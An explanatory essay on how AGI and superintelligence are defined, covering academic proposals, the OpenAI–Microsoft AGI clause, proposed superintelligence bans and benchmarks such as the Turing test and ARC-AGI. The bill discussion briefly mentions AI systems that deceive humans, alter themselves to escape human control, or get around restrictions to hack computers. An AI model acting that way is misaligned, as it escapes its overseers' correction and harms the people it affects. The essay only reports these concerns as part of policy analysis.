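Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

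That is true, but few people use "general" to mean "unlimited". A general hospital doesn't treat every illness. As Goertzel pointed out, one intelligence can still be more general than another.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they find that none of the leading definitions meets all three criteria. They reject the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no finite system could do well in the vast range of environments it covers. They also call the DeepMind framework infeasible, but this is harder to accept because people already do its tasks with finite resources.

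They propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new.

This separates the ability to learn a task from already knowing how to do it, which many definitions treat as the same thing. When a letter arrives in Georgian, the museum might prefer an assistant who can learn Georgian in a week to one who already knows it but can never learn anything else. The emphasis on learning also gives developers a reason to explore kinds of AI other than language models. But "any task humans can do" is as broad as the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, but a system that could quickly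 become either specialist would be general in the ordinary sense.

Average learning speed also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and Georgian in 30 days, while another takes 10 days for each. The second is faster on average if the two kinds of task are equally common (10 days against 15.5), but the first is faster if nine tasks in ten are like bookkeeping (3.9 days against 10). Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks have enough "utility" to count and consider the question largely separate from their argument, but the answer can determine which system is more intelligent by their own measure.

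### An essentially contested concept

Aguilera Briones gives a different reason why the argument continues. In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People who understand these words keep disagreeing about what deserves them, because the words both describe and praise. Two people can agree on every fact about a country, yet one may call it democratic because it holds fair elections while the other denies it because the rich have most of the influence.

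"AGI" has several of the features Gallie listed. It names an achievement with several parts, which people weigh differently. New cases can change how people apply the term, and each side knows that others use it differently. Gallie also required the sides to recognise a shared exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general.

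One way to test the idea is to stop using the word "AGI". Two people who disagree about whether the museum's answerer is AGI may agree immediately that it has expert knowledge in many fields and never acts on its own. If that leaves them nothing to argue about, their dispute was only about a label. Much of the debate over AGI seems to be of this kind, and more careful language would resolve it. People would still compete for the label itself, which can attract investment and regulation, and Gallie's account fits that competition well.

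Aguilera Briones also points out that definitions serve different purposes. A regulator who wants early warning of danger should accept some false alarms, but a judge deciding whether a company has met a condition should not. A forecaster needs a definition that follows a measurable trend. A vague definition may be good enough for a group that only wants a shared vocabulary. This is the most convincing argument for having several definitions, because it would still apply if everyone agreed about what intelligence was.

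The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no particular consequence follows when a company announces AGI, so businesses and governments can't use the announcement to decide what to do. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. AI affects the economy only as people build products and reorganise their work around it, a process Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

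Their argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole but weaker for effects that don't require wide adoption, such as the use of AI to develop more AI. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that, according to an OpenAI researcher, earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A threshold for the ability to develop AI could be worth watching even if no threshold for "AGI" is.

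### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For almost seven years, OpenAI's commercial relationship with Microsoft depended partly on the meaning of "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of 22 July 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI later explained that the board of its nonprofit would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system (quoted by VentureBeat). According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

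The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the contract defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, but changed the charter's "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". With billions of dollars at stake, lawyers could have argued about whether a team of agents was a single system and what counted as "most" work.

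In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a much more exact condition. According to the summary that Willison quotes, an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Those profits total about $100 billion, according to documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder says the profit condition adds to the charter's standard rather than replacing it.

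Evidence from the trial suggests where the number came from. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The threshold therefore seems to have marked roughly when investors would have received their promised return. That is a sensible time for a licence to end, but it is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence. The threshold was also not entirely exact. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, ask what it means for AI to "generate" a profit, and someone would still have to judge whether systems *could* earn the money.

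OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, which Microsoft had a reason to resist. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's power to make the declaration alone may have given it leverage, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Fletcher and Khan add that a contractual threshold can reward delay, ambiguity and gradual changes to the definition, even when the technology stays the same.

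The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2025), they said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It did not list the panel's members or the criteria they would use. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April 2026, in a further joint statement published by Microsoft (2026), they announced terms that did not mention AGI.

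| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 even if AGI came first | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
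| Cloud services | Microsoft's Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

The April statement says that the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Siegler reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Aguilera Briones cautions that the public statements do not explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any role.

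The companies tried a verbal definition, then reportedly a sum of money, then an expert panel, and finally calendar dates. The dates are easy to check but have nothing to do with what AI can do. This history supports the view that a definition that suits a mission statement may not suit a contract. It doesn't show that "AGI" is meaningless, since contracts often contain vague words such as "reasonable", which judges or arbitrators then apply. The expert panel was a similar solution, and nothing in the public statements suggests that it ever had a case to decide.

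### Vague boundaries and the Bay Area

A concept can have clear cases without a clear boundary. Nobody can say exactly when night begins, but midnight is night and noon isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator meets no serious definition of AGI, while a single agent that could learn any human job, work for years without help and outperform the best scientists would meet nearly all of them. Majumdar is therefore too strict in calling every unqualified claim undefined, since a claim can be true under every reasonable way of filling in the details.

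The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving there from New York can head in the right direction without knowing exactly where the region begins. The exact boundary matters only near the end of the trip. Similarly, the researchers who adopted the term "AGI" in the 2000s knew they wanted something broader than a chess computer, and they could look for it without an exact definition.

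People can disagree about what counts as AGI even when it is far away, so the amount of argument about the boundary now doesn't show that we are close. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, when no machine was close to satisfying most of them.

Comparing AGI to the Bay Area works less well when definitions differ on which improvements count as progress. Everyone agrees that San Francisco is in the Bay Area, and the disputes are about outlying towns. But more accurate advice would bring a question-answering system closer to DeepMind's standard for AGI and hardly any closer to Aguirre's, which requires a system to act without help. People who hold these two definitions can be like drivers who both say they are going to "the Bay Area" when one means San Francisco and the other means Tampa Bay. Even so, better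 memory and reliability would help a system meet almost any definition.

A definition of AGI can also affect what people build, whereas the name travellers use for the Bay Area doesn't change where it is. For example, a laboratory that adopted SAI as its goal would put more effort into fast learning and less into broad performance at release.

Finally, the exact boundary of AGI can matter in a way that the edge of the Bay Area doesn't matter to a traveller. Under the October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive licence once AGI was reached, so both companies needed to know what counted as AGI.

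## How superintelligence is defined, and whether it must be one agent

Most arguments about AGI concern the minimum a machine must do to qualify. Superintelligence is meant to lie far beyond that minimum, so its definitions should be easier to agree on. Nearly all require a machine to be far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, but they differ over whether it must outperform people individually or collectively.

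### From Good's machine to DeepMind's top level

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

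Good compares the machine with individuals, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the machine, or many copies of it, outdoing whole teams. Thousands of engineers design a modern chip together, so adding one machine that was better than each of them individually might hardly change the industry's pace.

The philosopher David Chalmers also compared AI with individual humans in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), but in three steps. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The mouse comparison vividly illustrates what "far above" might mean, but there is no scale for comparing the two gaps.

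In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He described three forms it could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Their combined performance across very general fields vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system, including today's organisations.
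- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees or dolphins.

A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense therefore doesn't have to be a single agent or autonomous, since one form he discusses is an "oracle", which only answers questions. The museum's answerer would be a superintelligent oracle if its advice were far better than any expert's.

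The top level of DeepMind's scale, "Superhuman", again compares a system with individuals, and requires it to outperform every human. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might also do things people can't, such as communicate with animals. All these definitions are about performance. Drexler complained in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, and a machine could meet most of them without learning anything new.

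### Better than anyone, or better than everyone together

A machine could be better than each individual human without being better than humans working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on one problem. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.

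Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of work. Suppose that a machine does slightly better work than the best expert in every field, but no faster. It would count as Superhuman on DeepMind's scale, and it would need 100,000 years to get through the same amount of work. How much copies or extra speed would help depends on whether the work can be divided:

| System | 100,000 expert-years of work that divides perfectly | 10 years of one expert's work that can't be divided |
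|---|---|---|
| One machine at expert speed | 100,000 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 copies at expert speed | 10 years | 10 years |
| One machine at 10,000 times expert speed | 10 years | About 9 hours |

The copies resemble Bostrom's collective form, and the fast machine resembles his speed form. They are equally good at work that can be split up, but only speed helps with work that must be done in sequence. Neither helps with a problem that no expert could solve in any amount of time, which requires a machine with higher-quality intelligence.

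For work that can be divided among copies, the gap between the two standards depends partly on hardware. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and they conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for one copy today would pay for 100,000 in a little over eight years. The same model could then get much of the way from "better than anyone" to "better than ten thousand experts" without becoming more capable. Genewein and colleagues warn, though, that more advanced systems may need so much more computing power that they use up the savings.

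Comparing machines with groups of people creates another problem, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, a group could solve any problem an ASI can by first building an ASI. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the imaginary experts to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Bostrom instead measured collective superintelligence against the present. The choice of date matters a lot. He noted that the human population has grown about a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that humanity today could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time.

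Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. A machine that runs exhibitions better than ten thousand experts would pass a comparison with experts, but it would fail this test if it did noticeably better still when a local curator told it which labels would offend visitors. Genewein and colleagues rejected the stricter test partly because people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

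Aguirre also sets the bar at collective human expertise. His "bare baseline" for superintelligence in Keep the Future Human is a large number of AGIs that each surpass the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. Dealing with them would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to another mind. This baseline is a population of agents, although Aguirre's definition refers to a single "AI system".

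A system that matched human experts in every field, without exceeding them, would be close to Aguirre's full AGI. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, because no person has anything like that range. They place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI but don't name it.

### Are corporations and states superintelligences?

If a superintelligence only has to do things that no individual can, organisations seem to be superintelligent already. Bostrom rejected this conclusion in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), saying that companies and the scientific community are not intellects and are much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he called firms and nations collective intelligences, but he still thought one would have to improve very greatly to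 become superintelligent.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that groups have a more basic limitation. No number of chimpanzees, however well organised, could learn to write, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could form a team that beats a chess grandmaster. There may also be problems that no number of humans could solve together but that a real superintelligence could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, makes a related argument in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that a company can do far more work than any one employee, but that on a task that can't be divided, it can do little better than its best employee.

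A small calculation shows what numbers can and can't do. If each person has a chance $p$ of finding the key idea for a proof, and $n$ people try independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 99.995%. With $p = 0$, it is zero for any $n$. A large group can therefore make a rare insight almost certain, but only if $p$ is above zero. Alexander's examples are convincing because $p$ does seem to be zero for the chimpanzees. For hard problems in science, it is much less clear whether $p$ is zero or just very small.

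The group also has to recognise the right idea when somebody has it. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played an online game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote with advice from several strong young players. He won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The evidence from this game is mixed, because the crowd probably played better than most of its members could have alone but still lost to one exceptional person.

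A natural reply to Alexander is that his examples don't allow the group to change. Eight-year-olds grow up and can take chess lessons. People who could not write eventually invented writing, though it took many generations. An organisation can also build tools that are better than its members. Nobody on IBM's Deep Blue team could have beaten Kasparov at chess, but their machine did in 1997. Alexander could answer that the machine did the thinking, so the example shows only that an organisation can build something that outperforms people at a task. That seems right, and it is why Genewein and colleagues don't let their imaginary experts build an ASI first.

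Another reply is that human groups are a poor guide to groups of machines. People have to put their thoughts into words and can share only a small part of what they know. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can copy a complete memory, and that similar systems can also share the raw signals from which they learn. Bostrom similarly wrote that a collective intelligence could become so closely integrated that it turned into a single large mind, which a corporation could not do however it was reorganised.

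Existing corporations and states fail the usual definitions because they are not far above human level at *virtually all* tasks. A state can map a continent, but it can't write a better novel than its best novelist. Genewein and colleagues account for this by comparing an ASI with the best that humans could achieve on each task, whether through one brilliant person or a group of the ideal size. The argument from indivisible tasks is therefore a good reason not to call Microsoft or France a superintelligence, but a weak reason to think a superintelligence must be a single agent.

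### How a group can become an agent

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes to ASI: scaling up AGI, new methods of building AI, AI that improves itself, and large collectives of agents. They imagine a society of such agents might consist of a few "super-collectives", whose members are nearly identical and share what they learn continuously. Or it might be a very diverse mix of specialists and generalists, organised by something like a market.

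Their account of how such a group could itself be an agent draws on *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. For List and Pettit, an agent has a representation of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on the world when it doesn't fit those goals. A group can have all three, but its judgements must be consistent enough to act on, and simple voting does not guarantee this.

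Suppose three of the museum's AI agents are deciding whether to borrow a painting. They agree that the museum should borrow it if the crate fits the van and the insurance is affordable, and not otherwise.

| | Does the crate fit? | Is the insurance affordable? | Borrow the painting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget agent | Yes | No | No |
| Loans agent | No | Yes | No |
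| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for borrowing the painting and then votes against borrowing it. The group can't act sensibly on all three votes, so it needs a procedure for correcting them.

One solution is for a central coordinator to collect the votes on the crate and the insurance, ignore the vote on borrowing, and use the first two results to work out whether to borrow the painting. The museum then borrows it even though two of the three agents would have said no. List and Pettit think cases like this justify treating the group as an agent in its own right, because its judgement on a question can differ from what most members think.

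The agents could also manage without a coordinator by keeping a shared record, voting on the questions in a fixed order, and rejecting any later vote that contradicts an earlier one. If they begin with the crate and the insurance, they will borrow the painting. If they begin with whether to borrow it, they will decide not to. Once they then agree that the crate fits, they will have to record the insurance as unaffordable, although most of them think they can afford it. This method is consistent, but it gives whoever sets the order a lot of influence over what the group believes.

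This example doesn't require much intelligence, since three mediocre programs with a good procedure could be a group agent and still be mediocre. Conversely, a huge market of competing AI systems might outperform every research field on Earth without having any goals as a group. If superintelligence is defined purely by performance, a capable enough patchwork AGI would be superintelligent without being an agent.

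### Superintelligence in laws and public statements

Politicians have started to use the word "superintelligence" even more loosely than researchers do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". NIST, the US standards agency, has a general page on its AI testing, guidelines and standards that is titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified eight days after Trump's speech. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence therefore has to define the term.

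The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The description does not mention autonomy, goals or a single system, so an oracle or a network of agents could qualify. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. This ambiguity matters little in a petition, which only has to identify roughly what its signatories oppose. They called for a ban until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

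A criminal law has to be much more exact. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they proposed in September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar offer two alternative tests. A system is a superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

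Under most other definitions, a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks is an AGI, perhaps a modest one. The test also doesn't specify which humans. If they are average adults, systems three levels apart on DeepMind's scale would both be superintelligences, and the ban would plausibly cover models already on sale. Later accounts of the bill set a higher bar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote for the Associated Press that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". The choice of verb could decide whether the law bans AGI or only more capable systems.

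Neither test in the summary requires autonomy. The disempowerment test requires an ability to plan and act, but a system that could overthrow a government only on a general's orders would meet it. The test would also cover a system with very narrow abilities, if skill at hacking and sabotage were enough. The summary's performance test refers to "an artificial intelligence system" and its disempowerment test refers to "AI systems". A court could probably treat a coordinated group of agents as a system under either test.

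The politicians describe something closer to a single, independent agent. Sanders asked the Associated Press whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". A speech in favour of a similar British ban, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described superintelligence as a "rogue power" that is "under no one's command". If superintelligence is dangerous because it is independent, a definition that leaves out independence will also cover systems that stay under control. The sponsors may want that, because people can misuse an obedient system and because it is hard to test for independence before a system has shown any.

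An earlier Senate bill includes autonomy in its definition of superintelligence. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an unofficial guide to S. 2938, describes systems that work autonomously for long periods, think at least as well as people in most fields, and might alter themselves to escape human control. The museum's answerer would not qualify, however good its advice became. The bill would have the government test advanced systems and advise Congress on how to manage superintelligence, possibly through nationalisation. It doesn't limit superintelligence to a single system either, though long autonomous operation fits one agent or a closely coordinated team better than a loose market.

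The list of warning signs in the Sanders and Casar bill may matter more in practice than its definition of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits.

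None of the traits that Reason and Roll Call describes requires human-level breadth, and most don't require autonomy. A narrow chemistry program could help to design a weapon, and so could the answerer. The research trait could belong to a group of specialised services like Drexler's, none of which is an agent. Such broad criteria make sense if the aim is to stop development well before superintelligence, but the ban would start far below anything that Good or Bostrom had in mind.

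Reason argues that the ban would already apply to current frontier models, and the sponsors' press release supports this. It said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Courts could reasonably disagree about whether doubling the pace is enough to meet the "greatly accelerate" wording, but as Reason points out, a system that automates the research would be covered at any speed.

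## Moving the goalposts when a test is passed

Researchers and companies can change their standard for AGI at any time, and each side accuses the other of doing so. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both Google executives, argue in *AI Is Evolving* that in one sense AGI may already be here and "we just keep shifting the goalposts". Musser observes that researchers used to keep redrawing the boundary between machines and people, whereas AI companies have lately been trying to erase it.

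### The AI effect

The executives' complaint is known as the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. According to Musser, this happened after programs beat people at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. If it happens every time, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent.

The defence is that a test only provides evidence of an ability, and a machine can sometimes pass without having the ability. Bayes' theorem shows how much a pass should change our minds. If $A$ means that the machine has the ability, then

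$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose we initially think a machine has a 10% chance of having the ability. Machines with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and machines without it would pass 1% of the time. A pass then raises our estimate to about 91%. If engineers find a trick that lets machines without the ability pass 45% of the time, a pass would raise our estimate only to about 18%. Passing has become much weaker evidence of the ability, even though nobody has changed their idea of what the ability is.

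This defence works only if the system used a trick to pass the test, or if there is at least good reason to suspect that it did. Someone who says "there must be a shortcut" after every success is only repeating what they believed before the test.

A field may seem to have moved the goalposts even when no individual in it has. The people who expected chess to require general intelligence may not be the same people who now deny that fluent conversation requires it.

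### Chess

Some people did expect chess to require general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue refuted this when it beat Kasparov in 1997. It won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could not play draughts or discuss its chess games.

People who had accepted chess as a test of intelligence were right to change their minds about the test after Deep Blue, because the machine was brilliant at chess and could do nothing else. That is a much better reason to discount Deep Blue than the fact that it worked by search. Brains have mechanisms too, and learning how something works doesn't make it less intelligent.

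### The Turing test

Alan Turing's imitation game, now known as the Turing test, looks much harder to pass with a trick, because the interrogator can ask about anything. In 1950, Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

The 2025 experiment in *Large language models pass the Turing test* used a three-party version of the test. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to decide which was the person. Random guessing would pick the program half of the time. In an earlier experiment, interrogators talked to a single partner and took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because an interrogator could call every partner human, which the three-party version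 prevents.

When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which made it statistically indistinguishable from the human participants.

The two baseline programs did much worse, with interrogators choosing GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%. ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. The result depends heavily on how well a program imitates the way people chat. The test doesn't mainly measure general ability, because ELIZA can match GPT-4o on it even though GPT-4o is vastly more capable at almost everything else.

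People disagreed about whether the result mattered. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, replied that briefly passing for a human had never been a measure of intelligence. He offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a carefully built version of the test, which he thought might cost \$25 million or \$50 million. In Communications of the ACM, he accepted that language models "pretty arguably" pass the test, but found this alarming. He compared it to the "ELIZA effect", people's readiness to credit a simple program with understanding, and warned that people tell chatbots their most private details.

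Marcus makes two separate objections to the Turing test. The first is that the test should be longer and more careful, which is a request for better evidence of the same kind. The second is that fooling people never measured intelligence. If he is right about that, a better version of the test wouldn't measure it either, and we would learn little from a machine's failure.

Melanie Mitchell wrote in the journal Science that the Turing test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* quotes her as saying that sounding fluent, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence". She also criticised a 2024 Stanford University press release that said GPT-4 had been one of the first AI systems to pass a rigorous Turing test. She pointed out that this "so-called Turing Test" consisted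 of comparing statistics. This is the reverse of the AI effect, since the university applied the name of a famous test to a different one.

### What ARC-AGI is meant to measure

The ARC-AGI tests have changed more openly than the Turing test has. Chollet introduced the first in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treated general intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can often produce it with enough programming or training data. A test of intelligence therefore has to use tasks that the system hasn't been prepared for.

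Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved them all.

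| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule that changes one grid into another | The same, but with more steps and interacting rules | Discover how a small game works and win it |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes, when successful |
| Early top score | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (best frontier model at release) |
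| Top frontier score by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Most approaches did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of the 2020 contest used a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models didn't help much until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 then did very well on it in December 2024, and ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months later. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one.

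The organisers had a reason for what looks like moving the goalposts. They had evidence that systems could get good scores without the ability they wanted to test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the correct solutions, so that the private puzzles are no longer really new to it.

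The foundation found a hint of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The test presented colours only as numbers, with no key to the colours and no mention of ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This suggests that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though it doesn't show how much the model's score depended on that.

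### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. In later levels, the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The foundation wanted to test exploration and goal-setting as well as reasoning, so the games require a system more like a planning agent than the earlier puzzles did.

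The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, its score for the level is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

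At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These scores are terrible even allowing for the severe scoring, because a system that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, and took twice as many actions as the human baseline, would have scored about 1.7%.

The foundation compared these scores with a human figure of 100%, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level, not that a typical person would score 100%. The human baseline also comes only from people who finished the level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the gap between people and machines in March was still very large, but about half as large as "100% against less than 1%" suggests.

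### What the harness changes

A language model doesn't remember a game from one move to the next unless the harness gives it a record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identified two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out a new plan before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

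OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

By September the foundation was reporting results from two harnesses. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on private games:

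| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness rather than the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a remarkable improvement for models released less than two months apart.

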